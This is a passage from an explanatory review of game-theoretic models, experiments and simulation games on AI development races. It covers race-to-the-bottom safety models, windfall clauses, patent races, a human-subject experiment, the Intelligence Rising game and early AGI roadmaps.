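Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and m, and a larger m means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score. If m is 1, this lets even the weakest possible team match a fully cautious leader, but if m is 4, it can make up for a capability gap of at most a quarter of the range.

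### How a lead buys safety

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three cases: the teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), they know only their own, or they know everyone's. The public case is the easiest to work through. Suppose that there are two teams, that the leader's capability is higher by Δ, and that the leader chooses safety level s. The runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s. Undercutting the leader therefore pays if

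s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > Δ/e

So the leader can't choose a safety level above Δ/e without losing the race. With a lead of 0.3, the highest level it can choose is 0.3 if enmity is 1 and 0.6 if enmity is 0.5. If the lead is at least e, the leader can be completely safe.

To get the average risk, one has to weight each possible lead by how likely it is. Small leads are more common than large ones, and the probability density of a lead of Δ is 2(m − Δ)/m². With e = 1 and m at least 1, the risk of disaster is

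∫₀¹ (1 − Δ) × 2(m − Δ)/m² dΔ = 1/m − 1/(3m²)

The risk is 67% at m = 1 and 23% at m = 4. If m is below 1, no lead is large enough for complete safety, and the risk is 1 − m/3. For other levels of enmity e, the risk is e/m − e²/(3m²) as long as m is at least e. Halving enmity at m = 1 therefore lowers the risk from 67% to 42%. These figures agree with the paper's general formula.

The 42% figure depends on the teams reaching the safer of two equilibria, an assumption the paper doesn't discuss. The leader wins only if its safety level is no more than Δ above the runner-up's. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it can choose 0.4 only if the runner-up stays at 0.2. If the runner-up drops all precautions, the leader has to lower its level to 0.2 to win, and then neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Both teams prefer the safer equilibrium, so they may well reach it if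 they can talk to each other. But if they always ended up in the worse one, halving enmity would leave the risk at 67%.

The advice for a safety-focused actor that is ahead is to protect its lead and use it to take precautions. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly reports that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a race as safe as one likes, because the subsidised developer can be careful and still win. An actor that is behind can help by making it clear that it won't sacrifice safety to win. The e in Δ/e is the runner-up's enmity, so a runner-up that only wants somebody to succeed safely puts no pressure on the leader. But if a more hostile team is in third place, the leader still has to worry about that team.

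### More teams and more information

The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster when enmity is 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams, m = 1 | Five teams, m = 1 | Two teams, m = 4 | Five teams, m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more risk. In the public case, this is because the best of five teams tends to have a closer competitor than the better of two. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take large risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. At m = 4 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

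More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they have no information. A leader that can see a competitor close behind has to cut its precautions, and at large m close competitors are much more common than weak winners, so public information is worse than private information in most cases. Armstrong and colleagues find that the order can reverse when both m and enmity are low. For example, at m = 1 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 42% with public information and 56% with private. This result again depends on the teams reaching the safer equilibrium.

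In 2013 Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman thought ignorance was close to reality, because AI groups knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. Laboratories now compare their models on public benchmarks, so the public case is probably closer today.

The model is also probably more sensitive to small differences in safety than real races are. The highest score always wins, however narrow the margin, so a tiny cut in safety can win the whole prize. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a post about a similarly simple two-player model, argues that the safety race there results from unrealistic assumptions, and replaces some of them. Several models from 2026 make winning probabilistic instead.

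### Openness and shared profits

Openness can mean telling others how advanced a team is or sharing the team's results with them. The table is about the first kind. The second kind shortens the leader's lead. In the model, a leader that publishes enough results to halve its lead also has to halve its safety level if nothing else changes, and this is the argument against openness.

But Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing discoveries as a way to build trust, along with merging projects and agreeing on common aims, and they warn that secrecy can hinder trust. The leader's safety level depends on Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity, so it stays the same if sharing reduces both in the same proportion. A laboratory that gives away half of its lead therefore needs to halve its competitor's enmity to keep the same safety level.

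Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) look at another way to reduce enmity in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to donate a share of any enormous profits they make from AI. If t is the share they promise and d is how bad they consider the donations compared with keeping the money (0 for just as good, 1 for as bad as a disaster), enmity is multiplied by

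(1 − t)/(1 − td)

Promising to donate half of the windfall halves enmity if firms value the donations as much as their own profits, but the clause has no effect if they place no value on the donations. Bova and colleagues find that firms often gain from signing, especially when the race is dangerous, and suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed. Enforcement is the hard part, because the winner of the race might be powerful enough to ignore the contract.

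### Does fragmentation make the race worse?

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) replace the score with a budget that each firm divides between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the risk of "doom" if it does. When the same total budget is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

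The model also has a critical market size, the number of firms above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that does it. Firms keep racing even above that number. Wioletta Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

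The critical size also determines whether it helps to limit firms' resources, such as computing power. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, extra resources can also make AGI safer, because the firms spend some of them on safety. Above the critical size, however, they make AGI more dangerous. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A cautious public project can help too, partly because private competitors respond by being more careful.

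Mattias Polborn, one of the three authors, had reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors a year earlier. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone's survival if it passes some unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless. Whether a given level of activity is an equilibrium depends only on the most reckless player. Whether fewer competitors are safer therefore depends on how they compete and how the danger builds up.

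### A disaster that cancels out

Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) makes the strongest case that racing is inevitable. In its model, two sides each decide whether to deploy AGI first. The first to deploy gets the prize, but both suffer equally if the system is misaligned.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prize is worth 5, deploying reduces a side's payoff by 1, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would reduce each side's payoff by 40. The side that deploys can expect 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 40 − 1 = −5. The other side gets no prize and can expect −0.2 × 40 = −8. Going first is better by 3, and the difference would be the same if a catastrophe reduced each payoff by 400, because the expected loss from a catastrophe is equal for both sides.

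In this example, a side would rather go first than second once the prize is worth more than 1.25. The prize must exceed 11.25 for deployment to have a positive expected value for the side that deploys, and 21.25 for it to have one for the two sides together. Tan calls the range from 1.25 to 11.25 the "suicide region". If the loss from a catastrophe doubles to 80, the top of the region rises to 21.25 but the bottom stays at 1.25, so the greater danger enlarges the region without discouraging either side from deploying.

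The race gets worse if each side thinks its own system is safer. Suppose a side puts its own chance of safety at 80% and its competitor's at 70%. Going first then seems to cut the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which adds 4 to the advantage of doing so. That side would deploy even an AGI with no economic value to stop the other from going first, and it would hurry more if it feared a catastrophe more. This is a danger for safety-focused actors, who often compete because they trust themselves more than the others.

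The cancellation depends on one assumption, however, which is that if this side waits, the other will deploy at once and with the same risk. The payoffs from the example look different if the other side might wait too:

| | The other side is about to deploy | The other side will wait |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −5 | −5 |
| Wait | −8 | 0 |

In the suicide region, waiting is clearly better if the other side will also wait, so on these payoffs mutual waiting is an equilibrium, as is racing. Tan takes the competitor's acceleration as given because the race is already under way. That may be a fair description of the present, but a model of sides that have already given up on restraint can't show that restraint is impossible.

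Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is to have each developer deposit money that it loses if it deploys without independent safety certification. The deposit would have to be twice each side's loss from a catastrophe. Tan admits that nobody could pay that much in the case of global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still help. The second is to share the prize. In the example, the runner-up would have to get about 47% of it for the leader to wait as long as the two sides would jointly want.

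In this model, verification lets both sides relax while neither is close to AGI, but may set off a sprint when one gets close. A limited disaster that serves as a warning wouldn't slow the modeled race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

### When restraint is in a competitor's own interest

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has published two game-theoretic studies of the race. According to Tan, the first, by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, treats it as a two-player prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Mutual restraint becomes stable when the expected harm from misalignment is larger than the advantage of being first. The second, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), models the race between the United States and China as a series of interactions instead of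 a single choice.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out when a country would want to stop racing. Each of two states either races toward superintelligence or pauses to make it completely safe. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. A racing state is more likely to beat one that pauses, but it isn't certain to. A safe win is worth 1, and both states lose C in a catastrophe. In the harshest version, losing to the other state is worth 0.

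In the original model of 2013, a disaster is worse than losing to a competitor unless enmity is at its highest. At that point the two are equally bad, which in these terms means that C is 0. Roussel and colleagues let C be as large as one likes even when losing is worth 0. Their formulas give the following results for two equally capable states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible:

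| Cost of a catastrophe compared with the value of a safe win | What happens |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 times | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 times | Both racing and both pausing are stable |
| More than 8.9 times | Both pause, whatever they expect of each other |

In the middle range, the states need to trust each other. With more technological uncertainty, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide who wins. Making defeat less terrible also lowers them.

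Suppose one state is ahead and would win 88% of the time if both behaved alike, and that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader then pauses whatever the other state does, but the other state races because it sees a chance to overtake. In this case, the leader's own caution isn't enough to secure a moratorium. It also has to make the other state fear a catastrophe more, or make coming second more acceptable.

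Roussel and colleagues argue that states are starting to see a catastrophe as worse than they used to, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. This is evidence of concern, but it doesn't show that any government considers a catastrophe 1.6 times as bad as winning the race is good, let alone 8.9 times. Their model also gives each state a single choice between two options, while real governments could slow down partly and change course later.

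Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow for both in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms continuously adjust how fast they develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady pace that neither controls. A disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm's AI is beyond what safety knowledge can handle, and a disaster would end both firms' profits for good.

Racing brings faster profit growth, while pacing (staying level with safety knowledge) avoids the risk of disaster. Suppose racing together would raise each firm's profits by 20% a year and pacing together by 10%. Both firms are then better off pacing if the average risk of disaster from racing is above roughly 10% a year. For pacing to last, neither firm can want to break away, so the model has three outcomes. The firms race if the risk is low and pace if it is high. In between, either behaviour can be an equilibrium.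 In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind catches up at full speed, while the leader goes only a limited distance beyond safety knowledge and then stops until safety knowledge or its competitor catches up.

High risk discourages racing in this model but not in Tan's, mainly because a leader who stops reduces the danger, and its competitor can see that it has stopped and respond. Stopping reduces the danger because the risk comes from the most advanced AI in existence. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress until they release a product. In the 2013 model, by contrast, knowing others' capabilities adds to the danger, because the teams choose once and can use the information only to undercut each other on safety. The firms in this model can use it to check that the other is still holding back. Other models let competitors adjust as they pass through the stages of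 a race.

### A prize for the fastest lab

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to quantify the race with a model of three labs. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable during the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. Finishing early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a competitor by 2.5.

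| | Share of computing power spent on capabilities | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Best common rule that delays arrival by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Best common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Under a common rule, the labs accept another month of delay if it reduces the total hazard by at least 0.25%. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3%, 33 times as much. This is partly because it counts only a third of the hazard it adds, but mainly because it doesn't want to fall behind in the contest for the prize.

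The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the importance of the prize so that racing labs would spend 50% on capabilities. The comparisons between the rows are more informative. If the risk of racing is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule still lowers it to 3.8%. But if the risk of racing is below about 12%, or takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no value of the prize makes the labs spend 50% on capabilities.

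If only one lab slows to the rate of the best common rule, the other two slow from 50% to 35% and the risk falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. Even if such audits made every lab raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would race faster in response and the risk would still be 54%. With the same 25% used for safety, a common rule would reduce the risk to 4%.

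Gan's account of openness is much more positive than the 2013 model's. If every lab published every capability result immediately, no lab could get ahead, so labs would gain nothing by hurrying and would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. In the older model, equally capable teams are the most dangerous, because any of them can still win by cutting corners. Publishing a result now and then narrows the gap between labs but still leaves them a reason to race. Gan notes that real releases come late, that labs keep some work private, and that foreign competitors can read the results too. The older model is therefore probably the better guide for a lab deciding whether to publish a single paper.

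### What a single distance hides

All these models treat safety mainly as something that takes time or resources away from speed. In a technology graph, a safety method can also be a prerequisite of something that competitors want. They would then adopt it out of self-interest, without needing trust or treaties. Suppose a new method halves the winner's remaining risk without slowing anyone down. In the 2013 model with two teams, m = 1 and enmity of 1, this lowers the risk of disaster from 67% to 33%, because the runner-up has already dropped all its precautions and can't respond by cutting more. In Gan's model, labs respond to more productive safety research by racing faster, which loses about 26 to 34% of the benefit, but such a method would still be very valuable.

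The models barely address who would produce safety knowledge. It advances at a fixed rate in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and labs in Gan's model devote a fixed share of their computing power to it. An actor too far behind to win can't contribute in these models by doing safety research for everyone else, although such an actor's best option in the four-node game was to work on safety method B first.

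Measuring progress as a single distance also allows for only one route to the finish. Armstrong and colleagues briefly consider other routes when they suggest steering research toward approaches where taking risks brings little advantage, which in their model means a high m. If a leader could move the whole field from a route with m = 1 to one with m = 4, the risk with two teams and an enmity of 1 would fall from 67% to 23%, a bigger improvement than halving enmity. One needs the graph to find out whether such a route exists, how much longer it is, and which of its steps also lead toward red nodes.

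## How being ahead or behind changes behaviour: staged races, an experiment and a role-playing game

Each team in the 2013 race model chooses its safety level only once. In a longer race, competitors can see who is ahead and adjust. Economists began studying this in the 1980s using patent races, in which the first firm to make an invention gets a patent and the others get nothing. Their models leave out safety, but they show when a follower gives up and how hard a leader has to work to stay in front.

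### When a small lead is enough

In the simplest model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), two firms do research at the same fixed intensity. A firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment rises with its experience, the total time it has spent on research. One firm starts earlier, so it has more experience as long as it keeps going. The patent is valuable enough for a firm alone in the race to expect a profit, but if both stayed in until the end, both would expect a loss.

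The late starter then drops out at once, even if it is only a day behind and has nearly the same chance of winning. Suppose both firms carry on. Eventually the leader has enough experience to expect a profit from then on even with a competitor, so it will stay. The follower won't reach that level until a day later, so it still expects a loss and has to quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower can't hope to drive the leader out and saves money by quitting at the start.

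This argument fails if the follower can leapfrog the leader. Suppose the firms must make a preliminary invention (a hard prerequisite, in graph terms) before they can work on the patentable one. The follower may make it first by luck, and the original leader may then quit. Depending on the costs and rates, the chance of leapfrogging can keep the follower in the race for a while or until one of the firms makes the preliminary invention.

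A follower can also catch up if the leader can't see what the follower is doing. In another of Fudenberg and colleagues' models, firms advance by zero, one or two steps per period and learn about each other's progress only afterwards. Two steps cost more than twice as much as one. A follower two or more steps behind quits, and the leader slows to the cheaper pace. If the firms are level and close enough to the finish, both hurry.

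When the leader is one step ahead, each firm has to guess what the other will do. Suppose that the prize is worth 20, one step costs 1 and two steps cost 3 (invented numbers). The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If they finish in the same period, the firm that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. In equilibrium, the leader takes two steps with probability 70% and one step otherwise, while the follower takes two steps with probability 20% and otherwise quits. The follower is indifferent between the two because taking two steps costs 3 and, in the 30% of cases where the leader takes only one, gives it an even chance of winning the prize, which is worth 10 on average.

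As firms see each other's progress with less delay, even a tiny lead again becomes enough to make the follower quit. This suggests a leading AI laboratory could discourage competitors by showing how far ahead it is without sharing its results. But firms in these models quit because they expect to lose money. A laboratory that can sell the second-best AI system, or that fears what the leader will do with the best one, may well stay in the race.

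### How effort depends on the gap

In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Christopher Harris and John Vickers modelled a race with many uncertain steps, in which competitors can vary their effort throughout. They concluded that the leader works harder than the follower, and that both work harder as the gap narrows.

A small race with invented numbers shows the same pattern. The prize is worth 1, and a firm that completes steps at a rate of r per year pays r²/2 per year. Suppose that both firms need one more step and work at the same rate. The position is then worth

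W = (r − r²/2)/2r = 1/2 − r/4

to each of them. A firm raises its rate until the cost of a little more speed, which is r, equals what success would add, which is 1 − W. This gives a rate of 2/3. Working backwards from the tie gives the other rows, in all of which the leader is one step from the finish:

| Steps the follower needs | Leader's rate | Follower's rate | Leader's chance of winning | Average wait until either completes a step |
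|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (level) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% | 0.75 years |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 80% | 1.6 years |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 94% | 4.2 years |

When the firms are level, one success decides the race. A firm with a comfortable lead has less reason to hurry, because the follower's next success would only narrow the gap. The follower has even less reason to hurry, because its next success can't win the race.

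If AI laboratories behave like this, even a safety-focused laboratory that intends to be careful makes the leader hurry too when it catches up. This is another reason for a weak actor to follow the advice from the tech-tree game and help with the field's likely next steps instead of trying to get there first.

### A race of safe and unsafe steps

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, add safety to a race with many rounds. In each round, a developer plays SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE costs c and moves the developer forward one step, while UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it forward s steps, where s is greater than 1. The developers divide a benefit b in each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to complete W steps wins a much larger prize, B. Outsiders may notice when a developer plays UNSAFE, in which case it earns nothing that round. Playing UNSAFE may also lead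 to a setback that wipes out all the developer's earnings. The chance of a setback is p if the developer always plays UNSAFE and proportionally lower if it does so less often.

With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, the average payoffs per round, before the prize and any setback, are:

| Own choice | Opponent's choice | Payoff with no detection | Payoff with a 50% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | SAFE | 1 | 1 |
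| SAFE | UNSAFE | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| UNSAFE | SAFE | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| UNSAFE | UNSAFE | 2 | 1.5 |

Developers in the model race in pairs within a simulated population. They tend to copy strategies that earn more and occasionally try another one at random, rather than calculating their best move. Some always play SAFE, some always play UNSAFE, and others start with SAFE and then copy the opponent's previous move.

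If the prize is large and near, the payoffs per round hardly matter. Two safe developers finish together after W rounds and share the prize, which gives each B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe developers finish s times sooner but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p, so each expects (1 − p)sB/(2W). Developers as a group are therefore better off being safe if

p > 1 − 1/s

But safe conduct also has to do well against unsafe opponents. Suppose that a developer is equally likely to meet either kind. A safe developer gets half the prize from a safe opponent and nothing from an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize from a safe opponent and half from an unsafe one, and gets it sooner, if there is no setback. Safe conduct pays better only if

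p > 1 − 1/(3s)

At s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, safe conduct gives developers the highest average payoff and spreads by itself. Between 33% and 78%, safe conduct still gives the highest average payoff, but unsafe conduct takes over, so Han and colleagues recommend regulation. Below 33%, unsafe conduct takes over and gives the highest average payoff, so Han and colleagues think regulation would do harm. That conclusion doesn't apply to a technology that endangers bystanders, because they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff alone.

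Copying the opponent doesn't change these thresholds. A developer that opens with SAFE against an unsafe opponent falls half a step behind and then moves at the same speed, so it never catches up and, in a short race, loses the prize.

If the prize is very far away, the payoffs per round decide the outcome, and developers can end up too cautious. With a 50% chance of detection, developers would earn more if all of them were unsafe than if all were safe, as long as p is below a third. But when half the developers are safe and half are unsafe, a safe one averages 1.4 per round and an unsafe one 1.35, even with no risk of a setback. Safe conduct therefore spreads, and Han and colleagues suggest that regulators should encourage more risk-taking in such cases.

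### Connecting the competitors

In the basic model, any developer can meet any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places developers at the points of a network, where a line between two developers means that they race against each other. Unlike a technology graph, this network contains no discoveries or prerequisites.

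The results barely change on a square grid, where every developer has four neighbours, but they change a lot on scale-free networks, where a few developers have many connections and most have few. Unsafe conduct becomes rarer on these networks for almost all the combinations of speed and risk that Cimpeanu and colleagues tried, in both short and long races. They conclude that governments may be able to influence a whole industry by concentrating on its best-connected members.

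This might apply to the many firms that build AI products, but probably not to the most advanced AI, because only a handful of laboratories build it and nearly all of them compete with one another. The version in which anyone can meet anyone is closer to that situation.

Neither version lets a developer react to its position in the race. Developers who copy their opponents respond to the last move, whether they are ahead or behind.

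### An experiment with real people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people play a version of this game. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company. The choices and payoffs in each round were the same as in the no-detection column above, with payoffs paid in an experimental currency worth £2 per 100 units. Each player could see the other's last move, progress and accumulated risk. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever had taken more steps by the end won 100 units, and tied players got 50 each.

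A player who won or tied could then lose everything. The chance was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

| Maximum risk | Expected earnings per player if both always play Safe | Expected earnings per player if both always play Unsafe | Share of Unsafe choices after the first round |
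|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that people would play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but they didn't. A separate question about gambles, meant to measure each person's attitude to risk, didn't predict Unsafe choices either. The 10% group played Unsafe somewhat more often than the other two, but the researchers added that group only after seeing how people behaved in the first two. More than half of the choices were Unsafe even at 90%, where a pair that always played Unsafe could expect to earn about a ninth as much as a safe pair.

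After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. The clearest was that participants responded to their opponents, with the odds of playing Unsafe about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just played it. People who opened with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later. The response to opponents fits the copying strategy in the 2019 model, but it is weaker in the kind of analysis the researchers had originally planned, where it narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057).

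The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a participant's odds of playing Unsafe by about 26%. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the participant's first move. But when the participant had just played Unsafe, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play, as it was in the estimate averaged over all situations.

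The effect of a lead is hard to measure partly because players get ahead in this game by playing Unsafe. Leaders therefore include many people who like to play Unsafe anyway, which can hide the effect if being ahead makes players more cautious. An experiment that gave some players a head start at random could separate the effect of a lead from players' existing preference for Unsafe.

The experiment also can't show that competition makes people reckless, because it had no comparison group that faced the same risks without a competitor. The stakes were small, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Someone who could ruin everybody else might be more careful, or might take the risk because they expected the other player to take it anyway.

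### Playing through a technology tree

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI. It usually has four teams, two playing the governments of the United States and China and two playing technology companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, a full game takes four to five hours.

Each turn represents two years. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to spend its AI research capacity. Teams make these choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep their actions secret. A facilitator then decides what happens using dice, judgement and each team's scores for military, cyber and diplomatic strength.

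Teams advance through a technology tree that includes both basic research and applications. The designers later simplified the tree to two lanes with four levels each, one for language and models of the world and the other for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The top nodes are two kinds of "radically transformative AI": a goal-driven AGI and a broad collection of AI services. The tree also contains safety technologies. When a team deploys a system, a dice roll usually decides whether it is safe, whereas the top nodes in Steiner's game are red or yellow in advance.

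Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. When all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. They told governments that safety was important but used most of their capacity to advance AI, and near the end they hurried to fill the gaps in their safety research. But in Gan's model, full openness slows the labs down. Companies in the game may have raced because they could still gain by being first to the next result.

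Often, several teams reached the top on the last turn. Each then rolled separately for safety, and a single failure caused a bad ending. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe (an invented figure), the chance that all are safe falls from 80% with one team to 64% with two and 51% with three.

Followers in the game rarely accepted defeat. Theft of research secrets was one of the most common events, and late in the game, surprisingly often, one side led in AI while the other led in cyber power. A successful theft could then let the follower catch up almost at once, a kind of leapfrogging that the patent models don't include. In "quite a few" games, the second-place side attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI.

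Teams in the lead weren't cautious either. No team delayed deployment because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this option in almost every game. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, at least one usually broke the agreement. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that things often went better when players paused before they reached the top of the tree. If so, teams should hold back before any of them is close to deployment.

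### Why the game is weak evidence

The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the outcomes of players' actions and are three of the paper's four authors. They kept written records of only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the account depends on memory. They give few counts and use phrases such as "quite a few", so readers can't tell how often something happened. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems, and the fourth author, who had not run any of the games, led the sessions where the facilitators compared their recollections.

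Some of the findings, such as governments falling behind, also follow partly from the game's rules. The designers made technology advance faster than they expected it to in reality, and they set up the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early.

The players were unusual too. In at least 25 of the 43 games, most of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. They came mostly from Europe and North America, and they had to guess how Chinese leaders would behave. Real leaders have advisers, laws and careers to think about, and they have to live with the results. Because destroying the world in a game has no real consequences, players may take that risk on the last turn rather than wait and possibly lose.

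Even so, the fact that many players knew about the dangers and still didn't stop suggests that awareness of the risk may not be enough. But we can't use this result to estimate how often a real company or government would do the same.

### Leaders, followers and room for caution

The best-supported point of agreement is that competitors respond in kind. The 2019 model includes a copying strategy, participants in the experiment tended to take risks after their opponents had, and companies in Intelligence Rising raced once they could see others advancing. A safety-focused actor should therefore expect its own shortcuts to make others less careful. Its caution may also make others more careful, but a careful actor still loses a short race to an opponent that doesn't respond.

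Close races are also the most intense in both the patent models and the role-playing game. Firms in the models work hardest when they are level, and teams in the game were most hurried when several of them neared the top together. The experiment's results about position are too mixed to add much here.

A firm that is far enough behind in a patent race gives up, which lets the leader slow down. But a government that is behind in Intelligence Rising is more likely to steal or attack, because it can and because it may see the leader's victory as a threat to its survival. A large lead therefore makes a race calmer only if the follower can accept losing. For this reason, Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that an agreement to respect other states' autonomy was critical. Such an agreement would work like lowering enmity in the 2013 model.

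That model also assumes that a leader will use a safe lead to take more precautions. There is little evidence that people do this. The experiment produced only one borderline result in support, and no team in 43 games held back a finished system. A safety-focused laboratory that plans to get ahead first and be careful later would be wise to decide in advance, preferably in public, what would make it stop.

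## Attempts to draw and measure the real graph

A simplified technology tree is enough for a game like Intelligence Rising, but a laboratory that wants to avoid red nodes needs a graph of real research. It also needs to know whether achieving a prerequisite speeds up the next discovery. AI researchers have tried several times to draw such a graph, with modest results. Economists have had more success at measuring one, though their graphs describe patents in general rather than the path to advanced AI.

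### The 2009 roadmap

In October 2009, a group of AI researchers met in Knoxville, Tennessee, to draw a roadmap to human-level AGI. Adams, Arel, Bach and colleagues (2011), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, describe what came of it. The nodes are scenarios that the participants suggested, each made up of tasks in a particular setting:

- Learning to play many unfamiliar video games using only the screen, the sound and the controller.
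- Learning in a preschool, as a robot or as a character in a virtual world.
- Working through the school reading curriculum and passing its tests.
- Understanding a story or scene and retelling it in another form.
- Making the same progress as human students in a high-school class.
- Entering a stranger's house and making a cup of coffee, which Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak doubted any robot would ever do.

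Adams and colleagues placed the scenarios on a chart with two axes from developmental psychology, one for a child's own reasoning ability and one for how the child learns from other people and their tools. Scenarios further along the axes require more mature abilities, but the chart has no arrows to mark one scenario as a prerequisite of another.

They also listed 14 areas of competence, such as memory, reasoning and social interaction, and deliberately left them unordered because any fixed order would have favoured one group of researchers. Those in robotics and deep learning often assumed that perception and movement should come before language and reasoning, while those who worked with logic tended to start with language and reasoning.

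*Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI*, by Gruetzemacher and Paradice, reports that the organisers had hoped for something like a road and were disappointed to end up with something like a mountain, with many ways to the top and no way to tell from the bottom which was easiest. The participants also struggled to agree on a direction because each advocated a roadmap that suited their own AGI design.

The roadmap has no arrows, so it measures progress much like a running total. Adams and colleagues suggested that a system that did well in half of the competence areas, across several scenarios, would represent very substantial progress, and that a system that did well in 90% would be "almost there". This method gives every area the same weight, so it can't identify a missing ability that is holding back all the others.

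By 2019 there had been impressive advances in video games, reading and grade-school tasks, which Gruetzemacher and Paradice counted as more than half of the roadmap, though they called the amount of true progress debatable. Language models have since learned to answer questions about stories and pictures and to pass school exams, without being given a body or taught in a preschool. They did so when no robot could reliably make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The roadmap also required an AGI to keep learning, but the early chatbots managed these tasks with parameters that stayed fixed during use.

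Reading and schoolwork didn't require a body or continual learning, though full human-level intelligence may still require them. Both camps at the workshop were partly right, since language came before skilled movement, as the logic camp's approach implied, but it came from deep learning.

### Maps drawn by experts

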